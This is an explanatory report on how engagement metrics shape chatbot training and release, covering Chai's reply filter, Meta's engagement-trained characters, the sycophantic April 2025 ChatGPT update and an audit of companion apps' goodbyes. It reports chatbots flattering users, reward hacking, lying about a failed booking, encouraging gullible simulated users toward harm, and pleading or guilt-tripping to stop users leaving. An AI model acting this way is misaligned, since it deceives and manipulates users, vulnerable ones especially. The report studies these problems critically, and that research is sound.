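# Engagement incentives and the interruption of long emotional conversations with chatbots

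## What engagement measures count and what interrupting a chat means

Hundreds of millions of people have started using chatbots since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Most want practical help, such as with a letter or a piece of code, but some come for company or to talk when they are upset. Chatbot companies track how long people chat and how often they come back. Several have also added safety measures, such as reminders to take a break, and a reminder that works shortens the chat.

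Suppose a user opens a chatbot app at eight in the evening, upset after a break-up, and is still typing at eleven. A growth analyst would count the long visit as a success, since the user evidently found the app worth three hours. A psychologist reading the conversation might worry that she was in distress and had talked to nobody else all evening. The usage log records only times and message counts, so it doesn't show whether the chat calmed her or upset her more. If the app had suggested a break at nine and she had taken it, the app's usage figures for the evening would have dropped, whether or not the break helped her.

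### Four measures and one small log

Engagement means how much people use a product, and companies measure it by time, messages or return visits. The basic unit is the session, one continuous stretch of chatting by one user. A session ends after a chosen period of silence, commonly half an hour in web statistics, and a shorter cut-off would split one long evening of chatting into several sessions.

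Mean conversation length is the average number of user messages per session. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), Irvine, Boubert and colleagues used it as a proxy for engagement at the chatbot company Chai Research and trained a system to increase it. Retention is the share of users who return on a given day after their first use, such as day 30. Daily active users is the number of people who use the product on a given day, however briefly.

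The log below is invented. Four people first open an app on 1 March, each row is one session, and nobody uses the app on any other day that month.

| User | Date | Minutes | Messages sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 March | 180 | 120 |
| Ben | 1 March | 4 | 4 |
| Ben | 2 March | 4 | 4 |
| Ben | 31 March | 4 | 4 |
| Carla | 1 March | 8 | 8 |
| Carla | 31 March | 6 | 6 |
| Dev | 1 March | 8 | 8 |
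| Dev | 2 March | 6 | 6 |

The users sent 160 messages in eight sessions, so mean conversation length is 20 messages. No session was close to that length. Ana's evening raises the mean, and the median session has six messages. The app had four daily active users on 1 March and two on each of the other dates. Ben and Carla came back on 31 March, thirty days after their first use, so day-30 retention is two out of four, or 50%.

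Suppose the app had stopped Ana after an hour and 40 messages. If she never returned, mean conversation length would fall to 10 (80 messages in eight sessions) and retention would stay at 50%. If she went to bed, felt better for it and came back on 31 March for a ten-message chat, mean conversation length would again be 10 (90 messages in nine sessions), but retention would rise to 75%. A company that tracked only conversation length would see the same drop in both cases, while one that tracked only retention would see no change in the first case and a gain in the second.

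A similar conflict appeared in the records of Zo, a social chatbot that Microsoft ran in the late 2010s. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) reports that the top tenth of users by number of sessions had fewer exchanges in each session, while the top tenth by session length came back less. The data are correlational. People who have long chats may differ from those who visit regularly, in which case shortening their chats would not make them regular visitors.

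### Companion apps and general assistants

A companion app is a chatbot product sold for friendship, romance or role-play, such as Replika or Character.AI. A general assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, serves many tasks. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining companion chatbot*, says they differ in their relationship with the user: an assistant answers a question and the session closes, while a companion keeps the same character and remembers earlier conversations. Their commercial logic differs as a result. The market-data firm Sensor Tower compared companions with dating apps in remarks relayed by DatingNews. Dating apps lose a customer whenever they make a successful match, but companions have no such natural end point.

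The distinction between companion apps and general chatbots is less clear in practice. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a spreadsheet formula in the afternoon may ask it at midnight why her sister has stopped calling. *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (2025), a scan of 110 companion platforms, found that general tools still account for most parasocial relationships with AI, meaning one-sided bonds like those people form with a television presenter. It also estimated that companion platforms receive between 1.1 and 2.2 billion visits a month worldwide, with an average session of 3.5 minutes, so most visits are probably nothing like Ana's evening.

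### Minutes per day

The high usage figures come mainly from Character.AI, where people chat with fictional characters, many of them made by other users. Sensor Tower's data for September 2024, which the Washington Post published and China Daily (2024) repeated, put the average user at 93 minutes a day, 18 minutes more than the average for TikTok and nearly eight times the average for ChatGPT (about 12 minutes). In 2025 Karandeep Anand, then the company's chief executive, gave an average of 80 minutes. The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones* compares this with 95 minutes for TikTok, 84 for YouTube and 70 for Instagram. In November 2025 TIME reported 70 to 80 minutes a day and more than 6 million daily active users.

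*Character.AI and ChatGPT are taking share of screen*, published in July 2025 by another data firm, Apptopia, gives a much higher figure of almost two and a half hours a day per user on the Character.AI app. Part of the gap may come from which users are counted. Apptopia gave the app about 8 million monthly users, while the company had 20 million in all, and people who install an app are likely to be keener than people who drop in on a website. Older figures from the company show how much this can matter. According to OMR's *Millions in revenue with chatbots*, visitors spent an average of 29 minutes per visit, but those who had sent at least one message averaged over two hours, more than four times as long.

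Even the comparison with TikTok depends on the source. The 2024 data imply a TikTok average of 75 minutes, while The Decoder lists 95, so Character.AI is ahead of TikTok in the first source but behind it in the second. The average also depends on which users are counted. If 6 million of 20 million monthly users use the service on a given day, and the 80 minutes describe only those users, the average across all monthly users is about 24 minutes a day.

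The 2026 figures for general assistants also depend on whether time is divided by monthly or daily users. *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026) gives Sensor Tower's estimates of time per user per month: about 215 minutes for ChatGPT, 120 for Claude and 100 for Gemini. For ChatGPT, that is about seven minutes a day, averaged over everyone who used it that month. *Gen AI Chatbots* (Blacker, 2026) uses Apptopia's data and divides by daily active users instead, which gives 34.7 minutes a day for Claude and 27.2 for Microsoft's Copilot. In the invented log, the same behaviour comes to 55 minutes per user per month by the first method and 27.5 minutes per user per day of use by the second. Apptopia's Copilot figure also needs some caution, because the firm had put it at four minutes per daily user in July 2025, so either users' habits changed drastically in half a year or the measurement changed.

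Averages are little help in understanding people like Ana. The share of users who spend unusually long in the app is more useful. According to Apptopia, 10% of ChatGPT's users spent 30 minutes or more a day in the app in June 2025, up from 3% a year earlier. Half an hour is still far less than three hours, and much of that time may be spent on work.

General assistants still matter because so many people use them. According to Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026), the ChatGPT app passed one billion monthly users in May 2026. At 215 minutes each a month, they spend about 3.6 billion hours a month on it. Character.AI's 6 million daily users, at 75 minutes a day, spend about 225 million hours a month. Both totals are rough and the underlying figures come from different dates, but if a sixteenth of the time on ChatGPT went to companion-style conversation, it would equal all the time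 spent on Character.AI.

The time users spent on Character.AI did not make the company profitable. It filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 with roughly 12 million active users. Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy* cites court documents that put its losses at $8 million to $9 million a month, largely because of the cost of computing power and AI specialists. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that the new chief executive, Colin Adams, blamed legal, regulatory and operational troubles. The service kept running while the company looked for a buyer. The operator pays for the computing behind every reply, so a longer chat brings in money only if it leads to a subscription, advertising income or a later sale.

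### The 0.15% estimate

Time figures don't measure what a chat means to the person having it. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) addresses this more directly, estimating that about 0.15% of users active in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI claimed about 800 million weekly users at the time, so the estimate corresponds to some 1.2 million people.

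The estimate concerns emotional reliance, an attachment to or dependence on a chatbot that displaces other people or disrupts daily life. Software flags conversations that seem to fit OpenAI's written description of it. Because emotional reliance is so rare, small flagging errors greatly affect the estimate. OpenAI compares this to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

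Hypothetical error rates show how far off the estimate could be. Suppose the software catches 90% of attached users and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others. If the true share is 0.06%, a million users include 600 attached ones. The software finds 540 of them and adds about 1,000 false alarms, so the reported share is 0.15%. If the software instead raises no false alarms but misses half of the attached users, a reported 0.15% means a true share of 0.3%. The same reported share could therefore mean about half a million attached users or 2.4 million. OpenAI published no error rates with the estimate and warned that its numbers might change materially as its methods improved.

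The estimate gives a rough order of magnitude for one week, under one company's definition. It does not show whether the chatbot produced the attachment or lonely people sought out the chatbot, or whether the same people are counted each week. If different people are counted each week, the total over a year would be much higher than 1.2 million. The 0.15% is a share of all users, including the many who only want help with code or homework. The share is bound to be higher among people who talk to ChatGPT about their feelings, but the published figures are not enough to calculate how much higher.

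### Four kinds of interruption

Companies can interrupt a chat in four ways, which differ in how much choice they leave the user.

The mildest interruption is the break reminder, a dismissible notice that appears during a long session and suggests stopping. Character.AI announced one in December 2024 for users who had spent an hour on the platform, along with other changes that *Character.AI retrains chatbot for teen safety following lawsuits* (2024) describes. OpenAI had added reminders to ChatGPT by October 2025. If Ana dismisses the notice, her session stays at 120 messages.

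Redirecting a chat means changing its course or pointing the user to human help, such as a crisis hotline, without ending the chat. OpenAI, for example, moves some sensitive conversations to a different model that it considers safer. Redirecting doesn't necessarily shorten a chat. OpenAI's sample answer to a user who prefers chatbots to people encourages contact with others but ends by asking what makes talking to the chatbot easier, which invites another message.

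A hard limit is a cap on time or messages that the user cannot dismiss. Character.AI had a two-hour daily cap for teenagers, according to eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, and from 25 November 2025 it barred users under 18 from open-ended chat. A time cap applies regardless of content, so it stops a cheerful role-play and a desperate conversation after the same number of minutes.

Ending a conversation means that the chatbot or the app closes a chat because of what is happening in it, and the user can no longer reply there. This is the strongest of the four interruptions because it responds to what the person has just written, and someone in distress may well take it as a rejection. The ranking is disputable, since the user can often open a new chat at once, whereas a daily cap holds until the next day.

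### Training on human feedback

A company can add all four around a chatbot, but whether the chatbot's own replies tend to prolong a conversation or wind it down depends on its training. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a vast amount of text, which makes it fluent but not a good conversation partner. People then compare pairs of replies to the same message and pick the better one. The developers use these choices to train a reward model, a second model that scores replies. A wider gap between two scores should mean that a person is more likely to prefer the higher-scoring reply. The developers then adjust the chatbot until its replies score well, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. To save money, they can instead leave the chatbot unchanged, have it draft several replies and send the user the one with the best score.

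A reward model can learn from signals other than the choices of paid raters. Users click thumbs up or thumbs down, and they also give feedback unintentionally when they write back or close the app. Irvine and colleagues collected their training labels automatically from user behaviour. Each signal has its own bias. People often like to hear that they are right, so training on their approval can encourage sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. Training on whether users write back would have marked nearly every reply Ana got in those three hours as good, because she answered nearly every one.

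## How engagement figures shape a chatbot's training and release

Chai Research built a system to get people to chat for longer and come back more often, and published its method in 2023. Its app offers characters that play friends, mentors or fictional figures. Irvine and colleagues looked for a way to increase engagement without paying anyone to rate replies. Meta has since trained on similar signals from far more users. OpenAI took a less direct approach in April 2025, when it released a version of ChatGPT largely because the people who tried it had responded well.

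### Chai's labelling rule

The underlying chatbot was GPT-J, an open language model that Chai had trained further on novels because ordinary dialogue data had made it dull. Chai then added a filter on top without changing the model further.

Chai judged the filter mainly by mean conversation length, the average that came to 20 messages in the invented log. For a set of sessions D, with |C| user messages in session C, the formula is

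MCL(D) = (1 / |D|) × Σ |C|, summed over all sessions C in D.

To build the filter, software first went through old chats and labelled each reply by what the user did next. In a chat of L exchanges, the reply in exchange i gets the label

yᵢ = 1 if i ≤ L − K
yᵢ = 0 if i > L − K

where 1 means engaging and 0 means not engaging. K is the number of further messages the user has to send for a reply to count as a success. With K = 1, a reply succeeds if the user answers it at all, so only the last reply in each chat fails. (The formula as Chai printed it puts one reply in both classes, but the text around it settles the matter.)

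Chai then trained a reward model on these labels. It used GPT-2, a small and by then old language model, to estimate the probability that a reply would succeed, given the conversation up to that point:

R(rᵢ) = P(yᵢ = 1 | rᵢ and the conversation so far).

The training data came from 50 million partial conversations, each ending in a chatbot reply, with a record of how many messages the user sent afterwards.

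The last step happens while the user waits. Out of N drafts of a reply, the app sends the one with the highest score:

r = argmax R(r), over the drafts r¹, r², …, rᴺ.

Chai settled on four drafts (N = 4). Sixteen drafts lengthened chats by roughly another 14%, but every doubling of the drafts doubles the computation required, and people dislike waiting. When Chai added an artificial one-second delay, conversation length fell by 3%.

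In a hypothetical chat of six exchanges, a user can't stop going over an argument late in the evening. The chatbot's sixth reply tells her that she sounds exhausted and that the argument will look smaller in the morning. She agrees and goes to sleep. With K = 1, the first five replies get a 1 and the sixth gets a 0. The sixth would also have got a 0 if it had insulted her and she had closed the app. With K = 2, which lengthened chats more than K = 1 in Chai's tests, the fifth reply would get a 0 too.

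This is an inference from the labelling rule, which counts every ending of a chat as a failure. Irvine and colleagues describe no such case, and one label among millions would change nothing. The reward model would learn to give advice to go to bed a lower score only if such advice tended to come just before the end of a chat. That seems likely, since the advice is meant to end the chat. A draft that suggests sleep would then tend to score lower than one that asks another question, even though nobody at the company had taken a view on whether users should sleep.

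### Longer chats and returning users

Chai measured the effect with A/B tests, in which a company gives two versions of a product to random groups of users and compares what they do. According to the paper's summary, conversations became up to 70% longer and retention rose by more than 30% in tests on groups of 10,000 new users. But the largest gain in length in the detailed results is 54%, and it combines the filter with a switch to a different chatbot. The filter alone reached about 51%. Most of the length tests ran for only twelve hours, too short to show whether users came back.

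Chai measured retention in a separate thirty-day test of three reward models. The first predicted whether the user would write again, the second predicted whether the user would accept the reply or request a new one (a "retry"), and the third predicted both. The gains below are relative to the same chatbot with no filter, so a 30% gain would raise a retention rate of 10% to 13%.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Day-30 retention |
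|---|---|---|
| The user writes again | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a retry | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The filter that lengthened chats the most raised retention the least. The filter that avoided replies people disliked brought back about twice as many extra users, though its chats were hardly longer than before. The retention figures have a margin of error of about 4.5 points either way, and the ranges for these two filters don't overlap. According to the summary, the longer conversations "translate" into higher retention, but the two headline numbers come from different tests, and the thirty-day test gives little reason to think that longer chats brought people back.

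This suggests a company could accept shorter chats without losing its regular users. But it doesn't show that users would keep coming back after being interrupted, because Chai changed which replies people got and never stopped anyone in the middle of a chat.

Chai's measure also leaves out the longest conversations. The company counted only chats of up to 100 messages, because a few very long ones could swing the average by themselves. On one day in October 2022, the app recorded about 531,000 conversations. Half had ten messages or fewer, but 1.2%, or over 6,000, had more than 500. Readers therefore can't tell from the published averages whether the filter made these very long chats even longer, and these are the chats in which a break reminder would appear.

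A year later, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Blending Is All You Need*, switched from counting messages to counting time. They reasoned that good conversations hold people for longer, and that retention may miss this. At any moment t, a user u counts as engaged if she interacts with the app shortly before or after it:

Eᵤ(t) = 1 if u interacts between t − Δ and t + Δ, and 0 otherwise.

The engagement of a test group at time t is the average of Eᵤ(t) over its members. Lu and colleagues call this the average time per visiting user, but the formula divides by the number of people in the group, including those who have left. A user who has deleted the app and a user who is asleep both score zero, and their scores differ only once the sleeping user returns to the app.

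### Meta's engagement targets

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a more recent account from Meta, describes a much bigger operation, in which the company trained 15 successive models for the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The stated goal was to increase engagement "breadth" and "depth". Breadth is the share of test periods, such as days, in which the average user is active. Depth is the average amount of use among those who use the product at all.

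An interruption affects the two figures differently. In the invented log, a test covering 1 to 7 March would show users active on 6 of 28 possible user-days, a breadth of 21%, and a depth of 37.5 messages per user. If the app had stopped Ana after 40 messages, depth would have dropped to 17.5 and breadth would not have changed. Meta's tests ran for seven days. If being stopped helped Ana sleep better and she came back on 31 March, a test of that length would record the drop in depth but not her return.

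Meta tried tracking whether the user replies within ten minutes, a signal very close to Chai's. Someone who leaves to call a friend and returns after fifteen minutes counts as not having continued. But Meta gave this signal a smaller role than Chai did. It used predictions of user replies and thumbs-up reactions to choose training examples, while the main reward came from paid annotators' choices of the more engaging chatbot reply. Nie and colleagues found data on user behaviour noisy even after heavy filtering, and they consider its use in reinforcement learning an open problem.

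Seven of the eight models that Meta released after the public launch in July 2024 raised both breadth and depth, by as much as 8.8% and 19.4% respectively. The exception, version 12, shows the risk of optimizing hard for a learned score. On conversations from real users, the reward model scored version 12's replies above its predecessor's about 71% of the time, an unusually high win rate. Yet depth fell by 2.9%, meaning people chatted slightly less. The model had learned to write replies that scored well, partly by using more emojis. Meta afterwards treated any win rate above 65% as a warning sign.

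The company also tracked the tone of the replies. The share with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60% over the 15 versions, and the share with a "preachy" tone fell from about 25% to under 18%. The second change is easy to defend because people generally dislike being lectured, but it could work against safety measures, since an annotator might label a reply that tells Ana to stop typing and get some rest as preachy.

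### Training on hearts

A different signal can push a chatbot the other way. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), another team at Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues, worked on Meta AI, the company's general assistant, where users can mark a reply with a heart. About one reply in a thousand gets one. The team trained a reward model on a million examples to predict hearts and combined it with reward models for helpfulness and safety. They compared three versions of the assistant that differed only in the weight given to hearts (0, 0.1 or 0.3). Each version answered at least a million messages from real users.

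Hearts rose by 9.7% with the lower weight and by 28% with the higher. The word "bye" also became more common, appearing in 0.72% of replies from the version without hearts, 2.0% with the lower weight and 2.8% with the higher. Both heart-trained versions ended their replies with a follow-up question about half as often as before.

People often give a heart at the end of a chat as a friendly way of closing it, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get one. So the assistant learned to say goodbye too often. In one example, a user says hello and the assistant thanks them for the nice chat and wishes them a wonderful day. Han and colleagues call this reward hacking, which means raising a score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

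Chai's rule lowers the score of the last reply in a chat, although that reply often gets hearts. In one of the paper's comparisons, a user says that their day is going badly. The version of the reply that scored higher on predicted hearts leaves out the closing question ("What's on your mind?") and adds a list of places to get support.

Hearts are still a poor training target, because the helpfulness score fell by 4% with the lower weight and by 16% with the higher, and the safety score fell too. Saying goodbye to a user who has just arrived doesn't serve that user either. But the experiment shows that training a chatbot on user behaviour doesn't necessarily make it try to keep users talking, since the effect depends on which behaviour the company rewards.

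### The April 2025 update to ChatGPT

Engagement figures can also influence which version of a chatbot a company releases after training. The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reconstructed the case for the New York Times in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, using interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

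OpenAI began to track usage closely in early 2023, when it hired an audience measurement firm. Nick Turley, who became head of ChatGPT, recalled that some colleagues didn't see why usage mattered. By April 2025, the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure.

For the April update, engineers made many versions of GPT-4o and kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety tests. The company then A/B tested these on some of its users. According to four employees, users preferred the replies from one version, called HH internally, and were more likely to return to it daily.

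Before release, HH also underwent what the company calls a "vibe check", in which Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, chats with each candidate. A member of the team told the newspaper that HH felt off, and that it pushed too hard to keep the conversation going and praised users excessively. OpenAI released it anyway, completing the rollout on Friday 25 April. Users complained immediately. When one of them mockingly proposed a café for soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday the company had decided to withdraw the update.

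OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that some expert testers had felt a model was slightly off, while the automated tests and the A/B test looked good. The company released the model based on the test results and later called that the wrong decision.

The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI writes that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some worried more about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that Model Behavior had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both could be true if the discussion never reached the formal review. OpenAI says its A/B tests measure things that include thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and "usage patterns", but it doesn't mention return visits, so the claim that daily returns counted in HH's favour comes from the newspaper's sources.

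The Times and OpenAI give largely similar accounts of the cause. The Times reports that OpenAI had given too much weight in training to exchanges that users liked. OpenAI's more detailed account is that the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked useful separately, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI published no figures with it.

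OpenAI trained the model on approval and considered return visits later, when it compared finished candidates. Neither account claims that it trained the model to prolong chats. The comparison resembles Chai's filter on a larger scale. Chai drafted four replies and sent the one that users were most likely to answer, whereas OpenAI prepared several models and released the one that test users liked best. Choosing among a few models allows much less selection than scoring millions of replies, but each choice affects every conversation that hundreds of millions of people have until the next update. A model that urged people to log off after an hour would be at a disadvantage in this comparison unless it made them more likely to come back.

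OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night to reduce the worst of the flattery, and on Monday it began fully restoring the previous version, which took about a day. That version, GG, dated from late March and also had problems. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and the Times counts GG among them. OpenAI kept GG because it did not want to lose its gains in mathematics, science and coding.

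OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let doubts about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the A/B results look good. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter OpenAI statement from the days of the rollback, also promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That aim is sensible, but long-term satisfaction takes time to measure, and first impressions of a chatbot tend to overstate it. GPT-4o stayed popular with some paying users. OpenAI (2026) explains that it withdrew the model once, brought it back after a group of subscribers objected, and then set 13 February 2026 as the date for removing it from ChatGPT.

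### Simulated users and the vulnerable 2%

Five months before HH, Williams, Carroll and colleagues published *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), an experiment on what thumbs-up training can do. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training, and had it talk to users simulated by other language models, which rated its replies. Then they trained it to produce more of what earned a thumbs up and less of what earned a thumbs down, and repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped improving.

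In one scenario, a user asks for help with a booking, but the booking tool fails and the user can't see the error. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through. In another scenario, which resembles therapy, users describe a temptation such as taking drugs and reward the chatbot for encouraging them to give in. The chatbot began doing so within a few rounds of training.

Real users would rarely all behave like that, so Williams and colleagues made the therapy scenario harder to exploit. They gave 98% of the simulated users an independent character and had them reward sound advice. The other 2% would reward harmful encouragement, and their descriptions hinted that they were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot. The model learned to tell the two groups apart, giving the majority proper advice and encouraging the minority to harm themselves. The result held when the researchers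 left out the statement that these users were gullible.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language barely detected the change. Adding safety examples, up to three quarters of the training data, reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations before training worked better in some scenarios, but in the booking scenario the chatbot switched from lying about the booking to talking users out of making one.

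The experiment used simulated users, so it can't show how common such behaviour would be in a real product. Each therapy chat was also only one exchange long, and the reward was based on approval, not on keeping users talking. The experiment is relevant to HH because an average can hide harm to a small group. In an A/B test with 10,000 users, a vulnerable 2% would be 200 people. If they liked the harmful replies and the other 9,800 got good ones, the approval rate would go up and the company would see only an improvement.

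### What an interruption costs the company

Stopping Ana after 40 of her 120 messages lowers the day's usage time, the conversation length and Meta's depth figure. It lowers retention only if it keeps her from coming back.

An interruption can also distort the training data. Under Chai's rule, the last reply before the interruption gets a 0, as if it had bored the user, unless the company removes or marks interrupted chats. Chai already had many such chats because it limited people who didn't pay to 70 messages a day. The limit appears in its records as a spike in conversations exactly 70 messages long.

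The effect on profit depends on how the company earns its money. If the user leaves m messages unsent, the company gains roughly

m × (c − a) + Δp × S

where c is the computing cost of answering one message, a is the income that one message brings in, Δp is the change in the probability that the user renews her subscription, and S is the price of renewal. The figures below are invented. Ana leaves 80 messages unsent, each would have cost 0.2 cents to answer, and a subscription costs $10 a month.

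| How the company earns from Ana | Income lost | Computing saved | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free use without advertising | 0 | 16 cents | +16 cents |
| Free use with advertising worth 0.5 cents a message | 40 cents | 16 cents | −24 cents |
| Subscription, renewal equally likely | 0 | 16 cents | +16 cents |
| Subscription, renewal 5 points less likely | 50 cents | 16 cents | −34 cents |
| Payment of 1 cent per message | 80 cents | 16 cents | −64 cents |

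Once Ana has paid a flat subscription fee, a long evening of chatting only costs the company money. Stopping her is profitable as long as it lowers her chance of renewing by less than 1.6 percentage points. If she chats like this on twenty evenings a month and the app stops her each time, the saving grows to $3.20 and the break-even point to 32 percentage points. Her heavy use then gives the company a financial reason to interrupt her. The incentive reverses if the company earns money from advertising or charges by the message, because each unsent message then loses more revenue than it saves in costs.

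The uncertain term is Δp. A subscriber may resent being cut off at a bad moment and cancel, or she may stay subscribed longer because the app has stopped keeping her up at night. Chai's thirty-day test suggests that people return more for replies they like than for long chats, but it did not measure renewals.

Chatbots also vary widely in how much computation they need. Lu and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 needed about 29 times as much as a small model on the same app, while a rotating mixture of three small models needed 1.4 times as much. A filter that drafts four replies and discards three adds more. An interruption therefore saves far more computation on a large model with a filter than on a small model without one.

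Chai's 70-message cap is a hard limit, like a safety cap, but users can pay to remove it. The cap saves Chai the cost of answering more messages from non-subscribers and gives them a reason to subscribe, so companies are evidently willing to interrupt users when it benefits them financially.

A company that depends on investors has a further reason to care about usage. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe OpenAI as under great pressure to justify its valuation, which means getting ever more people to use ChatGPT and pay for it. An internal "Code Orange" memo in October 2025 included a target for daily active users. A few cents saved on computing matter little compared with that target. Because Ana has already opened the app, a break reminder at nine o'clock would lower the count of daily users only if she stayed away the next day.

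## What chatbots say and do to keep a conversation going

A goodbye is a useful moment to study because the user has just said she wants to stop. Suppose Ana types at eleven that she is going to bed. The chatbot could wish her good night, or it could reply that there was one more thing it wanted to tell her. If she stays, any further messages come after she meant to stop. Earlier in the evening, an outsider couldn't tell whether a question from the chatbot kept her there or she would have stayed anyway.

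*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, 2026) summarizes a study, first released by De Freitas and two colleagues in 2025, of the moment when a user says goodbye. On three companion apps, nearly a quarter of users announced that they were leaving, and they did so more often after longer chats. The study therefore covers a minority of exits, but a long session like Ana's is more likely than a short one to end with a goodbye.

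### Six apps and 1,200 goodbyes

The researchers then audited six apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Flourish, which focuses on mental health and wellbeing. They held 200 short chats on each. After the chatbot's fourth reply, they sent a goodbye picked at random from a prepared list, such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded its response. The study's abstract calls these 1,200 "real" farewells, but the goodbyes were scripted and only the replies, which came from commercial apps, were real.

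Two people independently sorted the replies and found six tactics for holding on to a user who is leaving.

| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% |
| Emotional pressure to respond | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 20% |
| Fear of missing out | "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 16% |
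| Physical or coercive restraint | The character grabs the user's arm and says "No, you're not going." | 13% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | The character carries on as if the user had said nothing | 3% |

The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies combined two tactics.

Across the five apps that used the tactics, an average of 37.4% of replies contained at least one. The average falls to 31% when Flourish, which used none, is included. Leaving Flourish out also explains why some accounts mention five apps and others six. The Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reports that five of the six companies used the tactics.

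The rate of clingy goodbyes varied widely across the five apps: 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. Chai's low rate is surprising because the company trained a reward model to favour replies that users answer. The researchers reached Chai through a programming interface, which may not have used the same filter as the app, and Chai may have changed its models since it described them in 2023. Still, the ranking is a reason not to assume that training on continuation always produces clingy goodbyes.

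### What a clingy reply does to people

The audit could not show whether the tactics work, because nobody was really trying to leave. The team then ran preregistered experiments, filing its analysis plan before collecting the data. In the main one, 1,161 adults chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion the researchers had built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Each participant then had to send one of three goodbyes. The software randomly assigned each participant one of six replies: a friendly farewell or one of five tactics, with the rare sixth tactic left out. Participants could then leave or go on chatting for up to ten minutes. They received a small bonus for extra time but did not know about it beforehand.

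A separate group of 1,137 people read a short exchange from an invented app instead of chatting. In the exchange, the user says goodbye and the chatbot gives one of the same answers. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using such an app and to warn others about it.

| Answer to the goodbye | Further messages | Seconds stayed | Intention to quit | Intention to warn others |
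|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 | 35 |
| Fear of missing out | 3.60 | 98 | 43 | 36 |
| Restraint | 1.59 | 63 | 74 | 67 |
| Pressure to respond | 1.46 | 55 | 60 | 52 |
| Premature exit | 0.98 | 43 | 48 | 39 |
| Emotional neglect | 0.93 | 42 | 70 | 62 |

All five tactics made people stay longer and write more. The study's best-known figure, an increase of up to 14 times in messages after the goodbye, comes from the second row:

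(3.60 − 0.23) / 0.23 ≈ 14.7

The ratio is so large because people who got a friendly farewell wrote almost nothing afterwards. The promise of one more thing added about three messages and 82 seconds. That is a small part of an evening like Ana's, although a chatbot could do the same at the next goodbye.

Participants also answered questions about how the reply had made them feel. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained the extra messages. Curiosity explained them when the chatbot had hinted that it had more to say. Anger explained part of the increase in messages and words under every tactic, but not the extra time, which suggests that angry participants sent short, sharp answers. This evidence is weaker than the comparison between groups because participants rated their feelings afterward and the researchers could not assign anger or curiosity at random.

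The researchers read 250 conversations in which the participant had written back. A usage log would count all of these replies as engagement, but in three quarters of the conversations the participant repeated that they were leaving. About 43% answered politely, and some offered to come back later even after the chatbot had pretended to hold them by the arm. About 15% objected, calling the chatbot creepy or asking whether it was threatening them.

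A third experiment, with 1,160 people chosen to resemble the US population, compared chats of five and fifteen minutes. The hint at something unsaid worked equally well after both. So the effect doesn't depend on a bond with the chatbot, and the study doesn't show how much stronger it would be with one. Guilt had no effect here, but it may well matter to someone who has talked to the same character every night for a year. The experiment also differed from real life because participants said goodbye when the software prompted them, whereas Ana would have decided for herself.

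The risk to a company depends heavily on the tactic. Restraint and pleading put readers off badly, and restraint raised the rating for whether the company deserved to be sued from 17 to 37. The hint at something unsaid kept people in the conversation longest and did no measurable harm to the company's standing. Readers rated it more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but not enough to make them want to quit. These results reflect readers' intentions after reading one exchange, and actual users might quit more or less readily.

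De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette that companies that depend on engagement should reconsider the tactics, or perhaps keep only some of them. His data show which ones a company would be tempted to keep. In an A/B test that tracked both message counts and return visits, a character that grabs the user's arm might well lose, and one that hints it has more to tell would probably win. De Freitas also reports that people who noticed the chatbot was trying to manipulate them were less inclined to keep chatting out of curiosity.

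### Imitation, role-play and intent

An audit of replies can't show why an app sent them. Someone at the company may have instructed the chatbot to keep users from leaving, or a reward model may have given higher scores to lines that people answer. The chatbot may also have learned such lines from its training text without anyone noticing. The study also doesn't establish whether designers know how common the replies are.

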